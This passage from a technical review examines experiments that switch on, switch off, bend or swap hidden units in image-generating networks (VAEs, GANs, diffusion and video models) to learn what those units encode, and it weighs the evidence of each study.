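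The other selection rules did less well than the brain analogy would suggest. With five units on, the single-quiet-cluster, correlation and non-specific rules beat random selection on MNIST but lost to it on Fashion-MNIST and the combined data. Choosing from three quiet clusters beat random selection on all three datasets, but only narrowly (for example, 4.71 against 4.68 on the combined data). Of the rules in the sweep, only the low-active rule had a clear lead at five units on all three datasets.

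### Switching off busy units

Das and colleagues also tried the reverse, setting active units to zero. They had to switch off many more units before anything much changed, and the pictures then quickly became blurry or incoherent instead of gaining new features. They mention this only briefly and give no figures.

They think busy units are redundant, so the others can cover for a few missing ones. They also think these units are devoted to drawing the normal picture, so losing many of them spoils it. They are probably right, at least about redundancy, because training with dropout encourages it. The fully connected layers used 10% dropout, which sets a random tenth of a layer's units to zero at each training step. In a layer with about 208 active units, the decoder would have had to cope with losing around 20 of them at every step.

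Still, the comparison with switching on is uneven, because switching on changes a unit's value by more. If a unit with a maximum of 1.5 is currently at 0.8, switching it off changes its value by 0.8, while switching on an off unit with the same maximum changes its value by 3. Switching on would therefore have the larger effect per unit even if busy units were not redundant at all. Forcing the off unit only to 0.8 would make the two changes equal and keep its value within its normal range.

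### Do quiet units hold rare content?

Das and colleagues did not directly test the idea that low-active units hold features of a few particular images. They showed that forcing these units on tends to give unusual pictures, but driving a unit to twice its maximum could produce something odd whatever the unit normally does. They did not show which images activate each unit or what those images have in common.

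*Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?* (2022) gives some independent support from GANs. It examines PGGAN, a generator that learns to make small pictures first and larger ones later, and counts how many rarely active units are on in each picture. Ordinary pictures relied mostly on units that are often active. When many rarely active units were on, the pictures had unusual content, such as written phrases, and were more likely to have defects.

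These units came on by themselves, so the forced values used in the VAE experiments cannot explain this evidence. But the evidence from the count alone is correlational, and the code may be a confounder. The link with defects also makes "rare content" too simple a description, because a unit that seldom fires may draw something real but uncommon, or it may be part of how the generator fails. To tell these apart in the digit decoder, a researcher could collect the training images that normally activate a low-active unit and check whether they share the mark that the unit adds when forced on.

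## What changes in faces and artworks?

Faces and paintings have many more attributes that a viewer could name than digits and clothes do. Das and colleagues switched on low-active units and clusters in a face decoder and a painting generator, and saw glasses, facial hair, a sunrise and a waterfall appear. They judged the pictures by eye and did not count the results, so their work shows which changes are possible when units are switched on, but not how reliably they occur. Artists have since taken up a broader form of the technique, called network bending, and now apply it to diffusion and video models.

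### Faces

The face model is a VAE whose decoder turns a code of 128 numbers into a 64×64-pixel colour picture. Das and colleagues trained it on 200,599 CelebA photographs. When they made small changes to the hidden units, many of the effects could be described in everyday words. Glasses appeared over one or both eyes, parts of the face rotated, and some faces took on a tint. Others gained facial hair, looked older, or became more masculine or feminine. In a few, the shape of the face and the person's apparent ethnicity changed.

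The glasses cover only one eye, which suggests that the forced units draw something dark in one part of the picture, and that the decoder normally combines several such units to draw glasses. A unit that controlled the attribute "glasses" should add a complete pair, since hardly anyone in the training photographs wears a single lens. The change may also have just been too weak to bring out the second lens.

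Glasses and beards fit the idea that low-active units represent rare content, since most CelebA faces have neither. Masculine features and turned heads fit less well because they are common in the training photographs. Some of these changes may have come from the cluster rule, which picks units that are less active for the face being generated but may be active for many others.

### How strength affects a face

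Das and colleagues used twice the maximum activation for digits and clothes, but this was often too extreme for faces. They thought faces looked better with two gentler settings, the maximum itself and the unit's mean activation multiplied by a factor greater than 1.

These strengths can be very different, because the mean includes the faces on which the unit is off. If a unit is on for 10% of the training faces and averages 0.8 on those, five times its mean is only 0.4, half its average when on. Setting a unit to a scaled mean can therefore be a very mild change.

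Stronger settings blurred and distorted facial features, produced distinct colours, and covered parts of the face with large spots of black or other colours. Switching on more units had the same kind of effect as forcing each unit to a higher value. Most of the nameable changes came from weaker settings, which used fewer units, a smaller part of a quiet cluster, or a lower forced value.

Das and colleagues don't explain why faces need less strength than digits. One likely reason is that the changed layer is the last hidden layer in the digit decoder, while several more follow it in the face decoder. An out-of-range value in the face decoder can therefore push each later layer out of its usual range in turn. Viewers also quickly notice distortion in a face, but may take a distorted digit for an unfamiliar symbol.

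The gentler settings also make the face results somewhat better evidence about the units. At the maximum, each unit is forced to a value it reached on at least one real photograph, though the combination of values across the layer may still be new to the decoder.

### Why clusters gave the most control

Das and colleagues found the effects easiest to control when they switched on clusters of units that tend to fire together. They could adjust an effect by changing how much of a cluster was active, and different clusters tended to have different effects, such as rotating the face or ageing it.

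The low-active rule offers less control because it starts from a new randomly chosen unit each time, so its effect may differ from one face to the next. Clusters stay the same across faces, so a researcher can reuse one that worked.

Clusters may also have produced recognisable changes because they give the later layers input closer to what those layers received in training. If 20 units usually fire together when the decoder draws an older face, then training has adjusted the later layers to handle that combination. Twenty unrelated units forced on together would be a much stranger input. Nobody has tested this explanation on this decoder. A simple test would be to force on a cluster and an equally large random group, match the size of the change in pixels, and compare how many of the changes viewers can name.

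### Paintings

For artworks, Das and colleagues applied the low-active rule to the third layer of ArtGAN, the eight-layer generator trained on WikiArt. ArtGAN generates each picture in a given genre, such as portrait or landscape.

Colour, style, texture and sometimes shape changed. One picture gained what looks like a sunrise. In another, the middle of the scene turned into a waterfall. In a third, a circular shape became an arm and a head of hair like Elvis Presley's. Das and colleagues say that the added parts sometimes seem to fit the scene, and that the method works at least as well on these larger networks as on the small ones.

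These names depend more on the viewer's interpretation than "glasses" does. An orange glow near a horizon looks like a sunrise, and a pale vertical streak between dark areas looks like a waterfall, particularly in a small, loosely painted picture. The forced units may have added only the glow or the streak, which the rest of the landscape made look like a sunrise or a waterfall. Forcing the same units on in a few hundred other pictures would help to test this. If the units only add a patch of orange, the patch would also appear in portraits, where it would not look like a sunrise.

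### A few pictures, judged by eye

The face and painting results are selected examples. Das and colleagues describe the pictures in their main figure as random generations, but they chose the face settings by looking at the results and then reported the most striking changes. A second figure shows three ordinary faces and six altered ones, made with a mixture of settings to show the range of effects. No raters assessed the faces or paintings, and Das and colleagues don't report how often glasses appeared or include a table linking particular units to attributes. They call the face results preliminary and leave a full analysis to future work.

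The missing count for faces would be fairly easy to produce. A researcher could train a classifier on CelebA's "eyeglasses" labels and run it on 10,000 pairs of pictures. Each pair would be decoded from the same code, once with a given cluster forced on and once without. If the cluster added glasses to 60% of bare faces and random groups of units added them to 2%, the case for calling it a glasses cluster would be much stronger. The researcher would need to check the classifier by hand, because it might mistake a dark smear across the eyes for sunglasses.

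### Network bending

Forcing a unit to a fixed high value is only one of many possible changes. Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2021), in *Network Bending*, insert a function of the user's choice between two layers of a trained generator. The name comes from circuit bending, in which musicians rewire toys and synthesizers to get unexpected sounds. In the notation used earlier, where f is the part of the generator after the chosen layer, bending a set of units U with a function g gives

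x_bent = f(g(r_U), r_rest).

Switching on means that g always returns the same high value k, and switching off means that it always returns zero. Broad and colleagues also use several other functions. Some change each number separately, by multiplying it by a constant, subtracting it from 1, or replacing it with 1 if it reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Others shift, rotate, shrink or mirror a channel's map as if it were a small greyscale picture. Dilation expands the map's bright areas, and erosion shrinks them.

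The user can apply the function to every channel in a layer, to a random subset of them, or to a cluster. The generator's weights stay the same, so nothing needs retraining.

Unlike switching on, multiplying cannot activate an inactive unit, because a channel that is zero everywhere stays at zero whatever the multiplier. Where a channel is active, multiplying keeps its pattern and makes it stronger. For example, a channel that is high around the eyes will still follow their position from face to face after multiplication by 5. Forcing the whole channel to one value would erase that pattern.

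### Clusters based on position

Broad and colleagues worked mainly with StyleGAN2, then the leading GAN for realistic images, in versions trained on FFHQ faces and on LSUN churches and cats. The face version has 16 layers with 5,056 channels in all, far too many for an artist to adjust one at a time. They also report that changing a single channel usually does nothing meaningful, which they put down to redundancy. Their solution was to group channels that are active in similar parts of the picture:

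1. Generate 1,000 random pictures and save every channel's map for each.
2. For each layer, train a small convolutional network to look at a map and identify the channel that produced it. The network has to squeeze the map down to ten numbers before giving its answer.
3. Throw away the final answer and keep the ten numbers. Maps with similar shapes tend to get similar numbers, because so short a description leaves little room for fine distinctions.
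4. Average each channel's ten numbers over the 1,000 pictures.
5. Divide the channels into a preset number of groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each channel to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.

This gives five clusters in each of the first eight layers and three or four in each later layer, for a total of 68 in the face generator. An artist can also skip the averaging and compute clusters for a single picture. No step needs labels, so the method works on an artist's own collection of images.

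Network bending clusters channels by where in the picture they are active. Channels for eyelids, eyelashes and spectacle frames could all fall into one cluster because they are active in the same region, even if they seldom fire for the same people. Das and colleagues instead cluster units by how their activation rises and falls across pictures, which groups units that fire for the same kinds of face.

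Researchers also choose the number of clusters rather than discovering it. In a layer with 512 channels, five clusters contain about 100 channels each on average, and using 20 clusters would divide the face more finely.

### What bending does to faces and churches

Broad and colleagues illustrate the face clusters with seven changes to one generated face:

| Layer | Size of each map | Change to one cluster | Effect |
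|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8×8 | Multiplied by −1 | Facial features disappear |
| 3 | 16×16 | Multiplied by 5 | Layout of the face deforms |
| 6 | 32×32 | Switched off | Eyes disappear |
| 6 | 32×32 | Dilated by 2 cells | Nose grows |
| 9 | 128×128 | Multiplied by 5 | Textures and edges distort |
| 10 | 128×128 | Multiplied by −1 | Highlights on the face invert |
| 15 | 1024×1024 | Multiplied by 0.1 | Colours fade |

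The effects go from the whole face to its parts to texture and colour. The table alone doesn't prove that depth is the cause, because the function also changes from row to row. But in another set of examples, Broad and colleagues applied the same function with the same settings to whole layers at different depths, and the results again differed widely.

The eye cluster provides the best evidence that a cluster has a specific role. When it is switched off, the generator puts skin where the eyes would be. For the video artwork *Disembodied Gaze*, the artist switched off every other cluster in the fifth layer, and the eyes stayed intact, surrounded by a texture like hair and skin. Within that layer, then, the eye cluster is both necessary and sufficient for producing eyes. The video moves through many different faces, so the effect isn't limited to one. However, the video was made as an artwork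 rather than an experiment, and nobody counted how often the effect failed.

With churches, switching off was less informative. Broad and colleagues switched off a cluster in the third layer of the church generator and lost only a small piece of roof behind some trees. Multiplying the same cluster by 5 removed the trees and gave the church gabled roofs on both sides. They conclude that researchers cannot understand a group of units by switching it off alone, as Bau and colleagues had done in GAN Dissection, because other units can cover for the missing ones. (Bau and colleagues also switched units on.)

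They are right that one kind of change can reveal an effect that another misses, but these two changes differed greatly in size. Switching a unit off lowers an activation of 1 by 1, while multiplying by 5 raises it by 4. Multiplying by 2 would be the equal and opposite change, but they don't report it. A fivefold increase may also push the activations beyond what the later layers received in training, so the new roofs could come from overload rather than from anything the cluster normally does.

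Network bending was made for art, and its success is clearer there. Besides *Disembodied Gaze*, Broad and colleagues describe *Teratome*, a series of sharply detailed portraits with impossible anatomy, made by randomly disturbing the earliest layers. In *Fragments of Self*, a self-portrait shifts between recognisable and unrecognisable as a changing selection of the second layer's 512 channels is switched off. *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of ways to move a model's output away from its training data, lists extensions of the method to sound and to visuals that respond to music. Broad and colleagues had not yet run user studies, which they acknowledged they would need to show that the method balances control with surprise.

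### Training the inserted function

Users of network bending have to choose the function and its settings by trial and error. In *Hacking Generative Models with Differentiable Network Bending* (2023), Aldegheri, Rogalska and colleagues train the function instead. They insert a small network of two convolutional layers into a GAN that generates images of butterflies, and train only the insert. At the layer they used most, which has 64 channels, the basic insert has about 74,000 weights. Training takes 1,000 steps, or around three minutes on one graphics card.

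The training goal is a text prompt such as "Brutalist anime robot". A separate model called CLIP turns pictures and texts into points on a sphere, so that a picture lies near a text that describes it. The simplest version of training reduces the squared distance between the generated picture and the prompt. This tends to make all the outputs look alike, so Aldegheri and colleagues also tried a loss that rewards variety:

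L = −log [ e^(Q·K⁺/τ) / ( e^(Q·K⁺/τ) + Σ e^(Q·K⁻/τ) ) ].

Q is the point for one picture, K⁺ is the point for the prompt, and each K⁻ is the point for another picture in the same batch of 16. The loss is low when the picture is closer to the prompt than to the other pictures. The constant τ, set to 0.001, controls how sharply the loss changes with differences in closeness. The resulting pictures had more varied colours and textures.

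The first 16 outputs for several prompts appear unfiltered, which makes them more trustworthy than a selection of the best. The outline of a butterfly usually remains visible under the new colours and textures. This suggests that the layers before the insert had already determined the shape, while the later layers could still produce textures that no butterfly has.

Layout was much harder to change. Aldegheri and colleagues gave one version of the insert the coordinates of each position, so that it could treat left and right differently, and asked for a French flag. This version separated areas of colour more clearly than the plain one but did not produce three vertical bands, which they found somewhat surprising. The pictures alone don't show whether the later layers cannot draw such bands or training did not find the right settings.

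### Bending diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. In *Network Bending of Diffusion Models for Audio-Visual Generation*, Dzwonczyk, Cella and Ban (2024) were the first to apply network bending to a diffusion model. They wanted to make visuals that respond to music, and used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts.

Simple functions made simple changes to the picture. Adding 1 to every value made it greener, and multiplying by 10 near the end of the network made the colours more saturated. Other functions had effects that are hard to produce with photo-editing software. Applying a threshold just before the end made the picture look like stained glass, and adding a constant to a random 5% of the values changed only the background colour.

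But these changes were probably made to the unfinished picture rather than to hidden units. Dzwonczyk and colleagues describe inserting the function at layers of the network, but Abuzuraiq and Pasquier (2025), in *Explainability-in-Action*, infer from the source code that it acts at chosen denoising steps. This would explain why the "layers" run from 0 to 49 when the model takes 50 steps, and why the values being changed always form four 64×64 grids, the format of the unfinished picture. If so, the effects show how Stable Diffusion encodes its pictures, but reveal nothing about individual units inside the network.

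Rotations could change which meaning of a word the model depicted, an effect Dzwonczyk and colleagues call a "semantic shift". The prompt "a photo of a crane" produced a construction crane, but produced a bird when a rotation was applied at the very start. "Bass" and "cricket" also changed meaning. Dzwonczyk and colleagues suggest, as an extremely preliminary idea, that the model may arrange a word's meanings so that a rotation leads from one to another.

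A simpler explanation is that rotating the noise amounts to picking a different random seed. The picture starts as pure noise, made of independent random numbers from a bell curve with variance 1. The rotation replaces two of them, a and b, with a·cos θ − b·sin θ and a·sin θ + b·cos θ. Each new number has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and the two remain independent, so the result is another sample of ordinary noise. With an ambiguous prompt, a different seed may well give the other meaning. Mirroring the noise also produces an ordinary sample, and so, almost exactly, does the "inversion" that put a floating orb into an ocean. Ruling this out would require generating unrotated pictures from many seeds and counting how many show birds. The image experiments used a single seed.

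In a later paper, *Generating Music Reactive Videos by Applying Network Bending to Stable Diffusion*, the same team controlled the changes using both simple features of the music, such as loudness, and a neural encoding of it.

Abuzuraiq and Pasquier bent layers inside the network. They wrote a plug-in for ComfyUI, a program in which users build image generators by connecting boxes on a screen. The plug-in displays the model as a tree, and the user picks a layer and a function to apply to it. The plug-in can also alter the encoded prompt or the VAE that produces the final pixels. Abuzuraiq's plain-language introduction, *Model Bending (ComfyUI)*, shows the effect of adding numbers from −10 to 30 to a middle layer of SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator.

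They compare this with learning a craft. An artist who works with the parts of a model for a long time should develop a feel for what each one contributes. That seems likely for broad patterns, but it is harder with a diffusion model than with a GAN because the inserted function acts again at every denoising step. With 20 steps, the picture results from 20 changes, each made to the result of the previous ones.

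### Bending video models

In *AttentionBender*, Cole and Grierson (2026) provide the most systematic set of examples. They worked with Wan 2.1, an open video model with 1.3 billion weights in 30 blocks. They changed its cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the video draws on each word of the prompt, rather than its hidden units. They rotated, shifted, scaled, flipped, blurred and sharpened these maps, and made 4,560 videos, 304 for each combination of five prompts and three random seeds. For some videos, they changed the maps only for certain words, steps or blocks.

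Shifting the maps to the right moved the content to the right, but the subject often smeared or broke up. Flipping them vertically left a horse's head above its feet but deformed other parts of its body. Changing the map for a single word often had almost no visible effect. Changes had more effect in the first three of the ten steps than in the last three, and more in blocks 13 to 18 than in the first six or last six blocks.

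From this Cole and Grierson conclude that the model is highly entangled and has a lot of redundancy. They also suggest that cross-attention roughly distributes content over the frame, while other parts of the network encode what a horse looks like and which way up it goes. The failed flip is good evidence that cross-attention does not determine orientation by itself, but it doesn't show which part does, because they changed only cross-attention. They present their findings only as observations about one model.

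The follow-up tool in *Real-Time AttentionBender* (Cole, Fiebrink and Grierson, 2026) comes closer to switching on hidden units. It lets the user amplify, threshold or add noise to any of the 8,960 hidden neurons in each block and watch the video change at about 15 frames per second. Noise in the early blocks disturbed coarse shapes, and noise in the late blocks disturbed fine detail. Amplifying different ranges of neurons threefold in the first ten blocks produced differently structured scenes from the same prompt, which Cole and colleagues take as a hint that these groups have different functions.

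This is weak evidence because the user selects neurons by their position in a numbered list, and training gives that order no meaning, so a range of neighbours is in effect a random group. Tripling any two random groups would probably give two different videos. In the live display, the model also stores information about earlier frames to save time, and this memory can weaken or override a change. The user can clear or disable the memory, but then the model cannot keep a long video coherent.

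### Has anyone measured what artists learn?

Cole and colleagues call the result of this practice "material intimacy", a hands-on feel for how layers and neurons shape the video. Cole and Grierson based their account on their own experience as artists, and Abuzuraiq and Pasquier report no user study. Dzwonczyk and colleagues say artistic output is difficult to assess with numbers.

Knowledge of the network can be measured, even if artistic value may be hard to measure. Cole and Grierson have an unaltered video for each prompt and seed, so they could compute how far each altered video departs from it and check whether the middle blocks matter most. To test the artists, a researcher could show them a new prompt and a planned change, and ask them to pick the correct result from four videos. If practice gives them an intuition for how the network behaves, they should do better than people who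 have only seen its ordinary output. Cole and colleagues plan formal studies with media artists and a quantitative mapping from layers and groups of neurons to their visual effects.

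## Do groups of units handle separate parts of a face?

Groups of units handle separate parts of a face to some extent, at least by region. In several face generators, researchers have found groups of channels that mostly change the hair, the background or the face itself. The groups overlap, though, and their number depends on how finely researchers divide the channels.

Most of the evidence comes from two teams. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (*Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, 2018) copied activations from one generated face into another. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (*Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, 2025) set channels to zero in many different combinations. Both teams then grouped the channels by what they change in the picture. Das and colleagues, and later Broad and colleagues, clustered units by their activations instead. But a channel can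 be active around the eyes and have little effect there if the next layer gives its output small weights. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, 2026), who study neural networks in general, likewise group hidden neurons by their contributions to the output rather than by their activation patterns.

### Copying part of one face into another

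Besserve and colleagues call their procedure hybridisation:

1. Draw two codes, z₁ and z₂, and decode both into pictures, Original 1 and Original 2.
2. Choose a set E of channels in one layer.
3. Run the decoder on z₁ up to that layer, then replace the activations of the channels in E with the ones they had for z₂.
4. Run the remaining layers.

In the notation used earlier,

x_hybrid = f(r_E(z₂), r_rest(z₁)).

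If E controls only the hair, the hybrid should show the first person with the second person's hair. The copied values stay within their normal range, and each channel keeps its pattern of high and low values across positions.

To find out what a set of channels affects, Besserve and colleagues make many hybrids from random pairs of codes and average the size of the change at each pixel:

I(E) = average of |x_hybrid − x_1| over z₁ and z₂,

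where x_1 is Original 1. They also average over the three colour channels, which leaves a greyscale picture called an influence map. The absolute value prevents changes in opposite directions from cancelling out. If one hybrid raises a pixel from 0.3 to 0.5 and another lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4, the plain average change is zero, but the average absolute change is 0.2.

Averaging over faces works well on CelebA because the faces are centred, with the eyes at about the same place in every photograph. If their position varied, the averaged map of an "eye channel" would be blurred.

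### From maps to groups

Besserve and colleagues first compute an influence map for every single channel, and then group channels with similar maps:

1. Smooth each map by averaging over a small sliding window.
2. Set the top quarter of the pixels in each map to 1 and the rest to 0.
3. Write each map as one row of a table S, with a row per channel and a column per pixel.
4. Choose a number of groups, K, and use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to find two smaller tables, W and H, with S ≈ WH and no negative entries. Each of the K rows of H is a template, a typical pattern of influence. Each row of W lists how much of every template goes into one channel's map.
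5. Assign each channel to the template with the largest weight.

W and H contain no negative values, so NMF can only build a map by adding templates. The templates therefore tend to look like parts, such as a patch for the face and a patch for the hair.

In an invented example with four channels and a picture of six patches, the first template covers patches 1 to 3 and the second covers patches 4 to 6.

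| Channel | Patches it affects | Weight on template 1 | Weight on template 2 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1, 2, 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

Channel D goes into the first group, although a third of its influence is in the second group's region. Besserve and colleagues mention real maps that also spread over the regions of more than one cluster.

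The second step also hides how strongly and how evenly each channel affects the picture, because it marks exactly a quarter of the picture for every channel. A channel that affects the whole picture almost evenly still gets a region, made up of the pixels it changes slightly more than the rest.

The theoretical case for NMF is a proof by Besserve and colleagues that it recovers the correct groups of units in a toy model. In that model, each group depends on its own entry of the code and is the only group that affects some area of the picture. The proof doesn't carry over to real decoders, where every channel depends on the whole code.

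### What makes a group a module

Besserve and colleagues use "counterfactual" to mean the picture that a decoder would have made from the same code if some of its units had taken different values. They call an edit faithful if it always gives a picture that the unmodified decoder could have made from some code. The reconstruction distance that Das and colleagues computed is in effect a measure of unfaithfulness, since a faithful edit would score zero. Das and colleagues wanted a high score because they were looking for novelty, while Besserve and colleagues mostly want a low one, though they point out that an unfaithful edit can be a useful extrapolation.

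A group of channels is a module if the decoder can produce every setting of the group together with every setting of the remaining channels. Suppose the hair channels have two settings, dark and light, and the other channels also have two, pale skin and tanned skin. The hair channels are a module if each of the four combinations has a code that produces it. Replacing dark hair with light hair in any face then gives the later layers a combination that a code could have produced. If the decoder only ever pairs light hair with pale skin, copying light hair into a tanned face gives the later layers an input they never received in training, and the image may be distorted.

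Units can be modules even if some combinations of their values are more common than others. Suppose two units have values v₁ = z₁ and v₂ = z₁ + z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent and normally distributed. The values tend to rise together, but any pair is possible, so each unit is a module. If instead v₂ = z₁², the second unit is not a module, because v₁ = 2 always occurs with v₂ = 4. Copying v₂ = 1 from another picture would give the pair (2, 1), which no code produces.

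The usual approach to disentanglement requires each property to have its own entry in the code and the entries to be statistically independent. Besserve and colleagues argue that this is too strict for faces. Skin colour and hair colour are correlated in the data, but it still makes sense to change one without changing the other.

Exact modules probably don't exist in these decoders. In the VAE that Besserve and colleagues used, the code has 128 numbers, so the activations of a layer can vary in at most 128 independent ways. If the hair channels and the other channels could each vary in all 128 ways, producing every combination would take a code of 256 numbers. An exact module would therefore require the code's variation to divide into a part that affects only the hair channels and a part that affects only the others. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this division. The abstract of the conference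 version of *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* claims modularity only "to a certain degree".

### Background, face and hair

Besserve and colleagues first tested a small β-VAE trained on CelebA, with no more than 64 channels in any hidden layer. A β-VAE is a VAE that multiplies the penalty on the code by a constant, β. At an intermediate layer, NMF with three clusters gave one template each for the background, the face and the hair. Copying the face cluster from a second person's picture into the first gave the first person the second person's facial features but kept the original hair, without a visible seam.

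To check whether the clusters were stable, Besserve and colleagues divided the influence maps at random into three parts. They clustered the first and second parts together, then the second and third, and compared the labels the two runs gave to the maps in the second part. Over 90% of the labels matched with three clusters, but considerably fewer matched with four. NMF was also more consistent than k-means.

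This is good evidence that the three clusters don't depend on a few odd channels, but weaker evidence that the decoder has three parts, because a coarse grouping is usually easier to reproduce than a fine one. The face cluster could contain smaller groups for eyes and mouths that overlap too much for NMF to separate reliably.

Besserve and colleagues say that they could reproduce these results in a DCGAN of similar design, but the match looks looser in the appendix. Three clusters were again the most stable choice, and the hybrids looked good. However, one cluster combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head, another covered the rest of the face, and the third covered the sides of the picture, with both hair and background. A viewer would not name the first cluster as a part of a face, so a cluster can evidently be stable and give clean hybrids without matching a recognizable part.

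### Two layers at once

BEGAN, a later GAN, makes sharper and larger faces. Its training photographs were cropped more tightly, leaving little room for hair or background, and Besserve and colleagues found a single module for hair and background together. Copying this module clearly transferred the hair. The other two modules each affected part of the eyes. One affected their outline, along with the mouth and nose, and the other affected the eyelids and the shape of the face.

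Changing one layer had little visible effect in BEGAN. Besserve and colleagues had to copy the same cluster of channels in two successive layers, the fifth and sixth, which they attributed to the larger number of layers. This also limits what "module" can mean here, because the hair channels in the sixth layer can't carry all the information about hair. If they did, copying them alone would have transferred the hair. Other channels in that layer must carry some of the information, and copying the cluster in the fifth layer changes those channels too. BEGAN also has skip connections, which pass information around some of its layers, so some information may bypass an edit to a single layer.

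To check the quality of the hybrids, Besserve and colleagues computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much one set of pictures differs statistically from another. They used 10,000 pictures of each kind and scaled the results so that the distance between ordinary BEGAN faces and real photographs is 1.

| Hybrids made with | Distance from real photographs | Distance from ordinary BEGAN faces |
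|---|---|---|
| First cluster | 1.022 | 0.036 |
| Second cluster | 1.143 | 0.093 |
| Third cluster | 1.158 | 0.097 |

The hybrids are between 2% and 16% further from real photographs than ordinary BEGAN faces. That is a small loss of quality, but an edit that changed nothing would score even better, with distances of 1 and 0. The first cluster may have the best score because copying it changes the least. A fairer table would also list how much each cluster changes the picture. FID also compares whole collections of images, so it can miss a few bad hybrids among thousands of good ones. The reconstruction distance would test faithfulness more directly, picture by picture.

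The method also worked on BigGAN, a much larger generator trained on photographs of many kinds of objects and animals. Copying clusters between a koala and a teddy bear produced one picture of a teddy bear in a tree and another of a toy with a teddy's texture and a koala's colour. Besserve and colleagues suggest using such pictures to test image classifiers. They showed three randomly chosen hybrids to four classifiers. All four labelled the first a koala, but they split evenly on each of the other two.

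### Pink hair and stretched faces

Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020) later gave a stronger demonstration of the hair cluster in *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*. They again used NMF with three clusters, this time to find the hair channels in the last hidden layer of a face VAE. Reversing the sign of the weights that connect those channels to the red, green and blue outputs turned the hair pink. Also swapping the colour outputs made it green or blue. The haircut kept its shape in each case.

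Flipping the sign of the outgoing weights has the same effect as multiplying the channels by −1, because channels in the last hidden layer feed only the output, so the edit is a form of network bending. It deliberately departs from CelebA by making hair pink, a colour that hardly appears in the dataset. The result shows that this cluster influences hair colour more than anything else, and that earlier layers have already determined the shape. However, the evidence is only a few example pictures, and no one counted how often the colour spilled onto the skin.

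In the same paper, Besserve, Sun and colleagues also stretched every map in one layer to 1.5 times its width to compare what different layers do. Stretching an intermediate layer moved the eyes further apart, but each eye kept roughly its normal width. So this layer mostly determines where the eyes go, and later layers render them. Stretching a later layer caused slight vertical artefacts, which were worse when the VAE had trained for 50,000 steps instead of 10,000.

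Their explanation is that training constrains only the combined effect of the layers. Suppose two layers multiply their input by a and b, and fitting the data requires ab = 4. Multipliers of 8 and 0.5 then work as well as 2 and 2. In their analysis of a toy model, the random noise in training slowly pulls a and b towards equal values. If 8 and 0.5 described two separate features of the world, such as the spacing of the eyes and their shape, this drift would mix the features across both layers. Longer training could therefore make a decoder less modular even while its pictures improve. The worsening artefacts are consistent with this explanation, and an extra training term designed to counteract the drift reduced them. These results come from one VAE with few channels, and larger decoders may behave differently.

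### Sharing the credit between channels

Removing one channel at a time can be very misleading about what the channels do. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, show this in a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing one particular neuron hardly changed the score, but removing only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. When they removed neurons in many combinations and averaged the results, the same neuron ranked as the most important in the network.

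The average they used is the Shapley value, which economists devised for dividing a group's earnings fairly between its members. For two filters, A and B, that contribute to the brightness of one pixel, the Shapley value of A is

φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)],

where v is the pixel's brightness with the listed filters on. In words, add the filters in every possible order, note how much the pixel changes when A joins, and take the average.

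For example, the pixel might lie on a tooth. In one hypothetical pair of filters, either filter could brighten the pixel alone, while in another pair, both would have to be on.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness with neither on | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness with A only | 10 | 0 |
| Brightness with B only | 10 | 0 |
| Brightness with both | 10 | 10 |
| Drop when A alone is removed | 0 | 10 |
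| Shapley value of A | 5 | 5 |

Removing one filter at a time makes both filters in the first pair look unimportant, and it counts the same 10 points of brightness twice in the second. The Shapley values add up to 10 for each pair, the total to be explained. Filters that darken a pixel get negative values. But the Shapley values are the same for both pairs, so a researcher has to go back to the individual removals to see whether two filters back each other up or depend on each other.

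Dixit and colleagues used 32 generated faces to calculate Shapley values for the 1,987 convolutional filters in a DCGAN trained on CelebA. Each filter produces one channel and has a Shapley value at every pixel. These values form a map of the filter's contributions, and all the filters' maps add up to the difference between the finished picture and the picture with every filter off.

The total fits a generator with layers of 1,024, 512, 256, 128 and 64 filters, plus the three colour outputs. If that is the design, more than half of the filters are in the first layer.

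Testing every combination would take 2¹⁹⁸⁷ runs, so the values have to be estimated from a sample. A more basic problem is that most of a filter's average contribution comes from tests on a badly damaged generator, which may not produce anything like a face. In a random order, a filter is equally likely to join at any point. On average, half of the other filters are missing when it joins, and only about a tenth of its contributions come from a generator with at least 90% of its filters working. Hybridisation avoids this problem because every channel always has a value from some complete face.

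### Blond hair and closed lips

Dixit and colleagues then grouped filters with similar contributions. K-means failed, so they used the Louvain method. It treats the filters as a network, with stronger links between more similar filters, and searches for groups with more links inside them than expected by chance.

Removing one cluster turned brown hair blond. The hair was still there, so these filters seem to supply its dark colour, and others must produce its shape. This matches the pink hair in the VAE, where colour and shape were also separate. The cluster may darken more than hair, since removing one that also darkened eyebrows and shadows would give a similar picture. Checking whether dark backgrounds also became lighter would help test this.

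Removing the filters for teeth produced realistic smiles with closed lips, rather than a hole or a grey smear in place of the teeth. When Dixit and colleagues removed the filters for both eyes and teeth, dark shapes remained where the eyes should be. In contrast, StyleGAN2 filled in skin when Broad and colleagues switched off its eye cluster.

These results are example images, with no count of how often each change occurred. The double removal would also be easier to interpret alongside the same face with only the eye filters removed, because two removals can interact. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe the Sprague effect, in which a second brain lesion partly or completely restores an ability that the first one disrupted, and they found several pairs of units in their game-playing network that behave like this. Comparing four versions of each face (intact, without the eye filters, without the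 teeth filters, and without both) would show whether removing the teeth filters affects the eyes.

### Does the generator compensate?

When the lips close, only the input to the later layers has changed. The generator's weights stay fixed, so the closed lips cannot be a repair it learned after the loss.

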